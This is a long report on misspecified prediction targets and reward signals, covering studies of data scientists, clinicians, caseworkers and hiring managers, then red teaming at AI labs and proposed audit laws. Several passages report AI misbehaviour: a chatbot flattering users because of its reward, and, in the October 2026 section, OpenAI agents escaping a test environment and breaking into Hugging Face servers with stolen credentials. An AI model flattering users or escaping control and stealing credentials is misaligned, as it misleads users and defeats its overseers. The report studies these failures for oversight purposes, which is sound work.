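For *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025), Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues interviewed 15 data scientists, eight in education and seven in health care, about how they chose what their models should predict. Most started with the data they already had and adjusted the prediction target until it seemed good enough. They considered whether the target measured the right thing, how well a model could predict it, how simple it was, what resources it needed, and whether it would work at other sites.

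They were more willing to compromise on validity than on prediction. Several had fixed cut-offs for predictive performance, and one used an AUC of 0.7 to decide whether to go ahead with a project. But they often accepted a less valid target if it was simpler or cheaper. Guerdan and colleagues suggest that this is because performance can be expressed as a single number, while judging validity takes several kinds of evidence.

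One data scientist who wanted to predict complications of diabetes began with heart disease, found it hard to predict, and switched to a measure of kidney function. The new target was easier partly because it was closely related to test results already among the model's inputs, so the inputs nearly contained the answer, as doctors' orders did in the sepsis model. The data scientist was demonstrating a method and said the problem would have mattered more in a clinic.

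Colleagues can also push a team towards a worse target. Another participant had built a measure of students' engagement from several outcomes but expected software engineers and product managers to distrust it whenever it showed that a new feature hadn't helped, so the participant used a single outcome that was easier to defend. JPMorgan's traders had likewise questioned the model whose results they disliked.

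The interviews also include an error that a data scientist caught before release. A team was building a model to find patients in general care who might have coeliac disease. The model predicted test results accurately, but doctors had ordered those tests for people who already looked ill, and the team meant to use the model on everyone. The team could not solve this problem and abandoned the project. The pneumonia project had a similar problem because its data covered only inpatients.

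Several teams brought in specialists to review individual cases. One data scientist worked with vets to define animal diseases. They looked for animals that the current definition had put in the wrong group, changed the definition, and repeated this 20 to 30 times. At an education company, staff printed out student essays and asked former teachers to explain why each had received its grade. Software maintainers and chemists found faults in benchmarks in a similar way, but these teams reviewed cases while they could still easily change the label.

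The interviewers recruited data scientists through their own professional networks and required them to have some training or experience in education or health care, so the participants may think about validity more than most data scientists do. The participants were also recalling their own projects, and may remember their reasons as better than they were.

Specialists often see a model much later than the vets and teachers did. Sivaraman, Buck and colleagues (2025) point out in *Tempo* that most studies with decision-makers take place after developers have finished the model, when changing what it predicts means redoing much of the work. They describe a two-year field study of a hiring model in which recruitment experts noticed early on that it left out qualities they wanted in future staff and might repeat past hiring. The team added those qualities, but hiring managers still rarely followed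 the model's suggestions.

Sivaraman and colleagues built software that lets data scientists try different targets quickly while specialists examine the results for particular groups of patients or users. In three projects, it helped teams drop unworkable ideas sooner. The evidence is encouraging but limited, because the same people built and evaluated the software.

### What a visible performance score does

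Faster tools might lead people to choose worse targets if the tools show how well a model predicts but not whether it predicts the right thing. Guo, Gotz and Wang (2026), in *Risks and Opportunities in Human-Machine Teaming in Operationalizing Machine Learning Target Variables*, tested this with 48 science and engineering students who had some training in machine learning.

The students used data from a survey about university life during the Covid-19 pandemic. In one task they had to find a target to represent harm to a student's academic performance, and in the other, harm to mental health. They could use any of ten survey answers alone or join two of them with "or", which gave 10 + 45 = 55 possible targets. For each target they tried, the software trained a model and reported its sensitivity, the share of affected students the model correctly identified.

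Each student used two of four versions of the software. One version gave no recommendations, and the others ranked the targets by sensitivity, relevance to the goal, or both. A language model estimated relevance by comparing the target's wording with the goal's.

Students who saw only performance scores chose targets that were easier to predict but less relevant, even when the software recommended nothing. They began with relevant targets and drifted away from them as they tried to raise sensitivity. The versions that displayed a relevance score largely prevented this, and the differences in relevance were more than one standard deviation. Students who used the combined ranking also seemed to finish sooner, in about five minutes instead of seven, though that difference could be due to chance.

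Students in every group described their final choice as moderately relevant, on average. Those who had drifted apparently didn't realise it.

Displaying sensitivity alone was risky because a looser definition of the outcome can raise it without improving the model. Suppose a model has no useful inputs and gives everyone the more common answer. If 40% of students count as affected, it predicts "no" for everyone and its sensitivity is zero. If the developer adds a second complaint with "or", so that 60% count as affected, it predicts "yes" for everyone and its sensitivity is 100%. This effect may account for some of the drift in the experiment.

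One objection is that the researchers measured relevance with the same language model that some students could see, but they found the same pattern when they repeated the analysis using the students' own judgements of relevance. A more serious limitation is that they chose the survey answers so that relevance and performance would conflict. The experiment shows what people do when the two conflict but not how often that happens in practice. Guo and colleagues also acknowledge that specialists might pay less attention to performance scores than students do.

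### Clinicians asked about rules and about patients

*On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (Vallon, Overman and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on specialists. The study used records of 85,432 men with prostate cancer to predict who would be alive ten years after treatment. Some models predicted better survival for more advanced cancer, all else being equal, which makes no sense to a cancer doctor.

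The researchers asked five clinicians which patient characteristics should always lower the chance of survival as they increase. They settled on nine, including age, cancer stage and other illnesses. The researchers then trained one model with these nine relationships enforced and another without this constraint. On the full data, both had an AUC of 0.77.

The constraints barely reduced the cancer model's accuracy, probably because many of its odd patterns were noise, unlike the asthma pattern in the pneumonia records. The clinicians' knowledge also mattered, since the model became clearly less accurate when the researchers forced the nine relationships to run the wrong way.

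Six clinicians then compared the two kinds of model on individual patients. For each patient, they saw a bar chart from each model showing the five facts that had most affected its prediction and in which direction. They had to say which chart showed the better prediction. In 216 comparisons, they chose the model that followed the clinical rules 47.7% of the time, no better than chance. They were about equally confident whichever model they chose.

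The researchers emphasise a more hopeful result, that clinicians were more likely to choose the constrained model when the two models' explanations differed more. The odds rose by about 34% for each unit on their scale of difference. This suggests reviewers should concentrate on cases where the models' explanations differ strongly. But only one clinician saw each patient, and the result would be fragile even with a somewhat larger sample (*p* = 0.031).

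The same kind of expert could therefore state a sound rule but not recognise a model that followed it. The task may explain this, because a chart for one patient doesn't show what the model would predict if the cancer were more advanced, and the two models differed in that prediction.

### Overrides that corrected a faulty score

People who use a model every day may correct its mistakes one at a time by overriding it. In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began scoring calls about possible child abuse or neglect from 1 to 20 to help staff decide which to investigate. The score estimated the chances that a child would later be removed from home or be the subject of another call. If the score for removal was 18 or more, staff had to investigate unless a supervisor approved otherwise.

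The county later discovered that a technical fault had given the model wrong inputs, often zeros in place of real values. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores that staff should have seen and compared them with the scores they were shown.

Staff had followed the correct scores more closely than the wrong ones. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and about 30% of the rest. More than half of the investigated families in the first group later received services, compared with 15% of those investigated in the second. Staff also investigated the most serious cases at about the same rate however low the displayed score was.

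They were less successful when the score was too high. They still investigated 57% of the calls that the software wrongly marked for mandatory investigation, compared with 66% of all calls with that mark. Needing a supervisor's approval may have discouraged them from overriding the mark, and they may have thought that an unnecessary visit was safer than a missed case of abuse.

De-Arteaga and colleagues say the staff probably succeeded partly because they had heard the call, could look up the correct records themselves, and had learned to make these decisions before the score existed. Newer staff who have always had a score might do worse. The software didn't explain its scores, which may have encouraged staff to check the records instead of relying on a summary.

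The staff corrected many individual decisions while the fault continued, but there is no sign that they worked out that the inputs were wrong. If the software had displayed the inputs, someone might have noticed a zero where there should have been another value. An organisation can therefore override bad decisions correctly and still miss the error that caused them, unless somebody looks at the overrides together.

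The study also measures success against the correctly calculated score, so it can't show whether that score had the right objective. Sivaraman and colleagues cite research that gives some reason to doubt that it did. The county's staff said they cared most about immediate danger to a child, while the model predicted risk over a longer period. An override might reflect this disagreement rather than a mistake in the inputs.

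### Overrides that made hiring worse

Hiring managers did not do so well. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 companies that had introduced an online test for a low-skilled service job. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire anyone they liked. The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired one applicant and passed over another with a higher rating.

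The data covered about 91,000 people whom 445 managers hired after the test was introduced. The researchers judged the hires by how long they stayed, because turnover was very high and training took weeks. Half of the workers who left did so within 99 days. Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. Each standard deviation increase in the rate of exceptions was associated with jobs that were about 6% to 7% shorter.

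The test helped less where managers often ignored it. The researchers estimate that after the test was introduced, jobs lasted about 26% longer at places where managers ignored it at an average rate, but only about 9% longer where that rate was one standard deviation higher.

Managers might have made exceptions because the higher-rated applicants were unusually weak that month. Some of the applicants they passed over were later hired at the same place, which allowed a more direct comparison. Green applicants passed over for a red one stayed about 14% longer than the red one did. The difference was only 4%, and uncertain, when managers had chosen a yellow applicant over a green one.

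The researchers couldn't see job offers, so some apparent exceptions may be cases in which the green applicants turned the job down. The results were similar when they looked only at months with at least as many green applicants as jobs, when this was less likely.

Judging overrides by the outcome a model predicts is unfair to anyone who thinks that outcome is the wrong one. In the earlier notation, the label *Y* equals the construct *C* plus an error *e*. If an override replaces one person with another, then

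change in *Y* = change in *C* + change in *e*

A doctor who overrode a model to give a programme place to a sicker but cheaper patient would look mistaken to anyone who checked only spending. More generally, suppose an override improves the construct by one unit, but the label understates the chosen person's value by two units more than it understates the value of the person the model would have selected. Measured by the label, the override will look like a loss of one unit.

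Hoffman and colleagues partly addressed this by examining output per hour, which they had data on for about a quarter of hires. If managers had been accepting shorter stays in exchange for more productive workers, those who made more exceptions should have hired more productive people. They found no evidence of this.

The two studies are compatible. Allegheny's staff knew things that a malfunctioning score had missed, while the hiring managers were overruling a test that worked, mostly on the basis of interviews and CVs. The managers also didn't usually supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes. The researchers caution that discretion may be more valuable in skilled jobs. A high rate of overrides is therefore a reason to investigate a model, but it doesn't show whether the model or the people are wrong.

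### When explanations don't help

In Allegheny, staff could go back to the records. An experiment by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, published in the medical journal JAMA in 2023, tested whether clinicians could use an explanation to recognise that a model was wrong. According to McKnight's Senior Living, 457 clinicians took part. They read nine written cases of patients hospitalised with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were as causes. They saw two cases without any AI, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased.

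The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the clinicians were right about 73% of the time without AI, and that the biased predictions made them considerably less accurate. Some clinicians also saw explanations that highlighted what the model was using, such as low bone density in patients over 80, which is no reason to diagnose any of the three conditions. These explanations did not restore their accuracy.

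This is an important exception to the hope that experts will catch an error once they can see it. A doctor could read the asthma rule and disagree with it, but a clinician looking at a highlighted area on an image has to work out what the model is using there and why it is irrelevant. Jabbour similarly said that clinicians must understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate.

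The clinicians answered a survey about invented or selected cases, so they couldn't examine a patient or order another test. They might recover more often in a real hospital, where they can do both, but they might also do worse when tired or short of time.

### Building experts' priorities into training

Even when experts are right about what matters, developers can lose the benefit by applying that knowledge in the wrong place. Missing a case of pneumonia is worse than a false alarm, so developers often train a model with a larger penalty for missed cases, as the Pittsburgh team did. Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) found in *Misaligned by Design* that this penalty can backfire.

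The researchers, led by the MIT economist David Autor, trained neural networks to recognise diseases on chest X-rays. In one version, an error on a pneumonia case counted 99 times as much during training as an error on any other case. In the other, all errors counted equally during training, and the researchers applied the weight of 99 only afterwards, to the model's predictions.

The reason for the difference is easiest to see with only two possible answers. If the true chance of pneumonia is *q* and the weight is *w*, the weighted training rewards the model most for reporting

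*p* = *wq* / (*wq* + 1 − *q*)

With a weight of 99, the model should predict 96% for a patient with a 20% chance of pneumonia and 99% for a patient with a 50% chance. The patients' risks are very different, but the predictions are almost the same, so the model gains little by learning to tell them apart. Without the weight, it should predict 20% and 50%, and it gains much more from telling them apart. Developers can then use the formula to adjust the predictions.

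The researchers judged both versions by the weighted penalty, which should have favoured the model trained on it. The average penalty for pneumonia was 0.805 with weighted training and 0.749 with the later adjustment, about 7% lower. The adjusted model did better in each of five runs. It also did better on average for three other chest conditions and for pictures of cats and maple trees.

The effect on decisions was smaller. A score based on the final classifications improved by about 6% for pneumonia but didn't change for two of the other chest conditions. The researchers had also picked the weight of 99 themselves instead of asking doctors. Weighted training still beat an unweighted model that nobody adjusted, so developers who ignored the experts' priorities would do worse.

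Autor and colleagues add that weighting might help in tasks where the early learning is very easy, because it increases the reward for telling apart cases that are already near 0% or 100%. Their results also don't show that the Pittsburgh rules would have been better without the penalty, since those rules came from a different method and much less data. Another advantage of adjusting later is that doctors who change their minds about how harmful a missed case is can change one number without anyone retraining the model.

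### The errors nobody recorded

The nine cases probably make specialists look better at finding errors than they are. A misspecified objective usually becomes a case study because somebody noticed it. If nobody notices, the model keeps passing its tests and there is nothing to write about. False alarms are also underrepresented, because few people publish accounts of sound models they wrongly doubted.

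The effect can be very large. Suppose specialists review 200 models, 100 of which have a misspecified objective.

| | All models | Models the public hears about |
|---|---|---|
| Misspecified, and specialists noticed | 20 | 10 |
| Misspecified, and specialists missed it | 80 | 2 |
| Sound, but specialists objected | 60 | 1 |
| Share of misspecified models that specialists noticed | 20% | 83% |
| Share of objections that were correct | 25% | 91% |

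Nobody knows what share of errors specialists catch or how often their objections are right. In this invented example, they miss four errors out of five and three-quarters of their objections are wrong, yet someone who read all the published accounts would conclude that they catch most errors and are nearly always right to object.

Organisations have good reasons to keep quiet about such errors. De-Arteaga and colleagues write that technical faults like Allegheny County's are not uncommon but that organisations are not usually open about them, and they praise the county for its openness. Sivaraman and colleagues looked for studies documenting how teams had changed what their models predicted and found only four. They suggest there is "little incentive to publish nonviable specifications." The abandoned coeliac project is known only because an interviewer happened to ask.

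That project also suggests that the delays in the first table are longer than usual, because the public record over-represents disputes that lasted long enough to attract researchers, journalists or regulators. When a specialist objects during development and the team changes the label the same day, nobody records a warning or a correction.

The table also favours organisations that somebody forced or persuaded to open up. Facebook's decisions are known in detail because an employee copied documents, JPMorgan's because the Senate investigated, and Upstart's because it signed an agreement with its critics. A company with worse models would not appear in the table if it had kept them secret.

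Some comparisons suffer less from this problem. Doctors corrected one error in the liver score, while patients couldn't get anyone to correct another. Both errors concern the same agency in the same years. The hiring study covers thousands of ordinary decisions, including all the exceptions that no one thought worth reporting. The Allegheny study does the same for calls about children, although researchers could do it only because the county had found and admitted the fault.

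## Staffing red teams and evaluations at AI labs

AI labs already pay outside specialists to test their models. Much of this work is red teaming, in which people try to make a model behave badly so that its developer can fix the faults before release. A red team can do this well without asking whether the lab trained the model to pursue the right objective.

### OpenAI's outside testers

OpenAI has used outside red teams since 2022, when it launched the image generator DALL-E 2. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company organises them. Its own staff usually choose the first areas to test, because they have seen the early results and know what the model is likely to be good at. OpenAI then recruits people who know those areas, and they can narrow or widen the testing.

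OpenAI's red teaming has covered natural sciences, cybersecurity, medicine, law, elections, self-harm, and chemical and biological weapons, among other areas. The mix depends on the model. For GPT-4, OpenAI gave priority to science, cybersecurity and signs that the model might act autonomously or seek power. For the image generator DALL-E 3, it was more concerned with misinformation and bias.

Testers may get access at any of four stages, which have different uses.

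| What testers can use | What it is good for | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased model without safeguards | Seeing early abilities, in time to influence later training | Hard to use, and unlike the final product |
| Unreleased model with some safeguards | Testing whether the model refuses harmful requests | Still unlike the final product |
| Unreleased model and product with safeguards | Testing protections outside the model as well | May lack the monitoring that OpenAI applies after release |
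| Released product | Testing what users actually get | Users already have it |

For each problem, testers record the prompt, the answer, the type of fault and how serious they think it is. OpenAI's staff then decide whether the answer broke a company policy. If no policy covers it, they decide whether to write one or to change how the model should behave. They also turn testers' prompts into automated tests that they can easily rerun on later models.

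Red teamers discovered that GPT-4o's voice mode sometimes imitated the user's voice, and scientists assessed how well OpenAI's o1 models could plan biology experiments. Ahmad and colleagues don't say how long testers spend on a model, but they describe the work as so expensive and slow that smaller organisations may not be able to do it at scale.

### Microsoft's permanent team

Microsoft has had an AI red team since 2018. By October 2024 it had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products, according to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025). The team brings in specialists when it can't judge an answer itself. A language model can reliably spot hate speech or explicit sexual content, but Bullwinkel and colleagues say only specialists can accurately judge answers about medicine, cybersecurity or weapons of mass destruction.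 The team was also working with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines for testing how chatbots respond to people in distress.

The team plays ordinary users as well as attackers. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that a harmful answer is probably worse when the user did nothing to provoke it, yet most AI safety research assumes a hostile user. This matters for misspecified objectives because ChatGPT flattered people who were using it normally in April 2025.

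Microsoft's red team only identifies risks, and the product teams are responsible for fixing them. That leaves the red team free to criticise, but others decide whether to act on its findings.

Both papers describe practice up to 2024. OpenAI has since added more automated testing, including the simulated users it used to test GPT-6 Astra.

### Harmful outputs and misspecified rewards

Looking for harmful outputs is a different job from checking the reward signal. A tester checks whether a model will do something people would recognise as bad, while a specialist checks whether the answers that score highest in training are the ones people should get.

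Imagine a lab that trains a chatbot partly on whether users liked its tax advice. A red team might try to get the chatbot to help someone hide income. An accountant who knew about the reward could point out that clients are happiest when told they owe little, so the training will favour optimistic advice. Most of that advice would break no policy, so a red team might never report it.

OpenAI's approach to red teaming mostly serves the first job. All four kinds of access in the table let testers use a model or a product, but none includes the reward signals, their weights, or the ratings behind them. Testers can still notice symptoms of a bad reward. For medicine and law, Ahmad and colleagues suggest asking whether a model has become overconfident or invents more citations, and a reward for confident answers could cause both. But a tester who saw only the answers would have trouble tracing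 these problems to the reward.

Labs do sometimes employ specialists to decide what a good answer is. Physicians wrote HealthBench's criteria, and clinicians wrote ideal replies for ChatGPT in 2025. Both projects concern health, where labs obviously need outside help. The need is less obvious for business advice or schoolwork, although users there may be just as bad at judging the answers.

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer et al., 2024) reviews industry examples and the research literature. It describes red teaming as valuable but loosely defined, and argues that presenting it as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater". A lab could truthfully announce that a hundred specialists had tested a model even if none of them knew what its training rewarded.

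### How many answers someone has to read

Specialists can also look for faults by reading a random sample of a model's outputs. If a fault appears in a share *p* of outputs and a reader recognises it with probability *q*, the chance of finding it in any one output is *pq*. The chance of finding nothing in *n* outputs is (1 − *pq*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of finding the fault at least once, the reader needs

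*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *pq*)

The table gives approximate results for a specialist who recognises the fault half the time and a general reader who recognises it one time in twenty.

| Share of outputs with the fault | Specialist (*q* = 0.5) | General reader (*q* = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60 | 600 |
| 1% | 600 | 6,000 |
| 0.1% | 6,000 | 60,000 |

At two minutes per output, finding a fault that appears in 1% of outputs would take the specialist 20 hours and the general reader 200. The specialist is therefore cheaper if they charge less than ten times as much per hour.

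Small samples are enough to find common faults. To test an image generator for gender bias, Microsoft's team generated 50 images for each prompt and labelled them by hand. A sample of 50 will almost certainly include a fault that affects 10% of images. But there is about a 60% chance that it will contain no examples of a fault that affects 1%, in which case even a reviewer who recognises every instance will miss it.

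People who miss a fault once often miss it every time, for the same reason, but the formula assumes they may well recognise it the next time. Someone who doesn't know African American English will misread the same phrase in every tweet. If one reader in twenty recognises every instance and the other nineteen recognise none, a reader picked at random has at most a 5% chance of finding the fault, however long they read. The lab would need about 60 readers, each reading about 300 outputs, or a single reader who knew the subject.

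False alarms add to the work. If a fault appears in 1% of outputs, a specialist who reads 600 will correctly flag about three of the six faulty ones. If the specialist also objects to 2% of the sound outputs, that adds about twelve false alarms. Someone must then review all fifteen flagged outputs, preferably with a second specialist who can discuss them with the first.

Random reading is also a poor way to find faults that affect few people. Suppose a chatbot mishandles a fifth of its conversations with people who are manic, and one conversation in 2,000 is with such a person. The specialist would need to read about 60,000 random conversations, but only 29 if the lab could pick out the relevant ones. Picking out conversations and red teaming both involve looking where a fault is likely, which requires someone to have already thought of the fault. Random reading is better suited to a common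 fault that nobody has thought to test for, such as the GPT-4o update's flattery.

Real conversations are private, so a lab would need users' permission to show them to outsiders, and users who agree may differ from those who don't. Answers to invented prompts avoid the privacy problem but may miss whatever is unusual about real use.

### Checking the reward directly

Each patient selected by the health programme score was expensive to treat and usually ill, so reading outputs one at a time would not have exposed the score's flaw. A lab can test a reward more directly by giving specialists pairs of answers to the same prompt, one of which scored much higher than the other. The specialists say which answer they would want a client, patient or student to receive, without knowing the scores. If they often choose the lower-scoring answer, the lab needs to re-examine the reward.

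This test needs far fewer outputs, because it doesn't depend on finding a rare fault. With 100 pairs, the margin of error for the share of disagreements is at most about 10 percentage points. At five minutes a pair, that takes one person about eight hours. The lab should also break down the results by kind of question, since an average could hide a reward that works for coding but fails for medical advice.

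The specialists would need careful instructions. If the lab asked only which answer they liked, they might choose flattery, as users did in OpenAI's A/B tests. The lab should also show them whole answers, and whole conversations where possible, because the doctors who compared prostate cancer models from bar charts for single patients did no better than chance.

### Specialists at the start

Questioning a reward costs least before the lab trains anything on it, which is when the vets and teachers helped data scientists define their labels. A lab could describe a proposed reward to five specialists and ask them when a high-scoring answer would be bad for the person receiving it. Hiring all five for two eight-hour days, at $200 an hour each, would cost $16,000.

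Specialists who are involved early may still miss the problem. The doctors in the pneumonia project helped choose the variables but explained the asthma pattern only when someone showed them the rule. So it makes sense to consult the same people again once the first model is trained, and to show them what changed.

A general-purpose chatbot answers questions on almost any subject, so no lab can consult every profession about every reward. Experts are probably most useful in fields where users can't tell a good answer from a bad one and a bad answer can have serious consequences, such as medicine, law and personal finance. Even then, a few specialists can't represent a whole profession, and a lab could choose people who tend to agree with it.

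Labs may also object that reward signals are trade secrets. They can reasonably keep exact formulas and weights from competitors, but specialists can still criticise an objective without them, as patients did with the UK liver score. A sentence such as "we reward answers that users mark with a thumbs-up" would be enough for many specialists to start asking questions. Ahmad and colleagues raise the related concern that outside testers who see a model early may gain an advantage in their own research or business. A lab can limit this with confidentiality agreements, provided they still let specialists report problems to someone.

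### Written objections

OpenAI's testers had doubts about the GPT-4o update, but it is unclear exactly what they told the managers who approved it. A lab could avoid this uncertainty by letting any tester file a short written objection that the manager must answer before approving a release. The objection might contain a few examples and, if possible, a test that could prove the tester wrong. The manager would either run the test or explain in writing why it wasn't worth running.

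This takes little effort and would produce a record of how often such warnings are right. In the earlier invented examples, either 12% or 44% of testers' warnings were correct. A lab could usually tell these two rates apart with 20 warnings on record. Six or more of the 20 would be correct about 3% of the time if the true rate were 12%, and about 93% of the time if it were 44%. The lab would have to follow up every warning to find out which were correct, including those about models it released anyway.

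Some testers may hesitate to put objections in writing, especially if company lawyers worry that the objections could later appear in court. A demanding form would also discourage testers from reporting the kind of vague unease that turned out to be justified in April 2025. Testers should be able to write that a model feels wrong and attach five conversations.

### Power to delay a release

Banking regulators ask that a model's reviewers have expertise, independence and the authority to force changes. The outside testers that AI labs use usually lack that authority. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem when they write that red teaming needs to be paired with thresholds set by outsiders and with ways of holding developers accountable for the risks that testers find.

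When a specialist objects to a release, a short delay, say three days, might be better than a permanent veto, which would let one mistaken person block a good model. The delay would end unless further tests or a second specialist supported the objection. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how often objections are right and how much damage a faulty model would do. If 12% of objections are right and the extra tests would catch the fault, a three-day delay is justified when releasing a faulty model does at least as much damage as 25 days of delay. If 44% are right, that threshold falls to about 7 days. Both thresholds double if the tests catch only half of the faults.

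When a company delays a release and loses customers, it will see that loss more clearly than the harm it avoided. This is a reason to set the rule for delays before a particular release is under consideration.

The power to delay a release must also belong to people who will use it. JPMorgan's reviewers did not use the power they had. Reviewers might be more willing to ask for a three-day delay than for a cancelled launch. The team whose release they can delay should not decide their pay or promotion.

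### When specialists disagree

Specialists will often disagree, as the clinicians who reviewed ChatGPT's replies did, and this limits what a lab can learn from one person. If most doctors reject an answer that the reward favours, the lab still has some evidence that the reward is misspecified, even if a few approve of it. If they split evenly, the lab can leave those cases out of training or reward answers that ask the user for the missing information.

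Some disagreements, such as those over which patient should get a donor liver, are about what people should value. More expert ratings won't resolve them. Someone in the organisation has to make the choice and explain it, preferably after hearing from the people it affects.

### Work that people can't judge

Ahmad and colleagues warn that as models improve, testers will need more knowledge to judge the risks of model outputs. If their knowledge falls short, the number of outputs they must read could quickly become unmanageable. Under the sample-size formula, if a fault appears in 1% of outputs and a specialist recognises it only once in 200 times instead of half the time, they need to read about 60,000 outputs instead of 600.

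Other AI models can help by pointing people to the outputs that most need attention. Bullwinkel and colleagues have automated much of their testing, while people still set priorities and define new kinds of harm. But a model used as a judge can share the faults of the model it judges, especially if the lab trained both on the same ratings.

Specialists may be able to check a model's reward even when they can't follow its work. They can name an outcome that matters and later compare the model's results with it, as researchers did when they compared the health programme's score with illness. An engineer who can't follow an AI system's design for a part can still test whether the part breaks. These checks are much less useful for advice whose effects take years to appear, or for mistakes that nobody can undo.

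### The October 2026 dismissals

Outside evaluators depend on a lab's staff for information. OpenAI is in a public dispute with three former safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, over how they handled such information. They specialized in AI safety rather than a field such as medicine, but their case matters to anyone who has to pass a lab's information to outsiders.

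In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The evaluation nonprofit METR investigated at OpenAI's request and published a detailed report in late August. On 1 October, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026).

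The researchers replied in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, gives both sides. Korbak wrote that talking to METR was his job and that OpenAI had told him it fired him over how he did so. According to the letter, Balesni worked with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, and removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. The researchers said they feared the company's statements about them had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety, and they urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company.

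OpenAI responded with an internal memo and a public statement, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). The company said an investigation had found that the three dismissed employees broke clear policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no further detail about what they had done.

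The two accounts are partly compatible. An employee whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still share something the rules forbid, and a company can enforce a genuine rule more strictly against people who cause it trouble. To decide between these possibilities, an outsider would need to know what the researchers shared and how OpenAI has treated similar cases.

OpenAI has good reasons to control what leaves the company. Ahmad and colleagues warned in 2024 that a new way around a model's safeguards could help attackers if it got out. But an evaluator who receives only what the company is comfortable sharing may miss the fault. Even if OpenAI was right about all three researchers, colleagues who can't tell what the three did wrong may now share less than the rules allow.

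Labs could reduce this risk by agreeing with the evaluator, before work starts, on which materials the evaluator will receive and who decides doubtful cases. The evaluator should be free to disclose that a lab refused a request, but not to publish the requested material. A clear list of materials would also help the lab, because violations would be easier to prove.

### Auditors that the companies hire

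In September 2026 six companies signed a White House agreement on AI safety that included independent audits. Duball describes the agreement as a continuation of self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have since agreed to hire an external auditor and set up an internal team to monitor model safety, both by 31 December. They also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the end of January 2027. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the commitments are voluntary and set no deadline for finishing the audits.

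A company that picks its own auditor can pick a lenient one, and an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to soften criticism. Giving auditors secure pay and control over their reports would help, but Upstart's monitor had both, and the company could still reject the monitor's main recommendation.

Anthropic has proposed a legal version of this model. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises a confidential draft that Politico obtained and Anthropic confirmed. Independent evaluators would register with the US Commerce Department and periodically examine labs and their models. Labs could pay them, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of a kind the bill lists would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment.

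The government could then block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from its developer's control. That may be a sensible limit on a power to ban products, but it would not let the government block a chatbot whose training reward made it flatter people, however many people it affected.

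### The SAFE AI Act's evaluators

Three members of the House of Representatives, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, released a discussion draft of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act on 2 December 2026. The bill would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use or release, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Two rival bills, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, would instead rely on independent organisations for evaluations.

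The SAFE AI Act would give evaluators more independence and standing than any lab's current testers. Their jobs would not depend on the company's approval, and they would report their findings to someone who could stop a release. They would also see models before the company used them internally, when a fault may be easier to correct. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Maloy says the bill "brings in an outside set of eyes to check their work".

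Expertise is harder to secure by law. The government would have to find people who understood frontier models and compete with the labs to hire them, then find doctors, lawyers and other specialists to work alongside them. Evaluators who spend years inside one company may also start to see its problems the way its managers do, much as JPMorgan's reviewers shared the traders' view of the old risk model. Moving evaluators between companies every year or two would help, though they would lose some of what they had learned about each one.

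Companies will worry about leaks, since a government evaluator could see the secrets of several competitors. But labs already share unreleased models with outside testers under agreed limits, so the risk of leaks justifies strict rules for evaluators more than it justifies excluding them.

The draft's main purpose is to prevent severe harm from powerful models, and it would let the government limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities. Evaluators could satisfy such a law by testing models for dangerous abilities without examining the reward. If Congress also wants them to catch misspecified objectives, the standards could require labs to describe each reward signal in plain words, say what it stands in for, and let specialists compare high-scoring and low-scoring answers.

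None of this will happen soon. The bill has one Republican sponsor. Hashim and colleagues report that most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, though the Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately.
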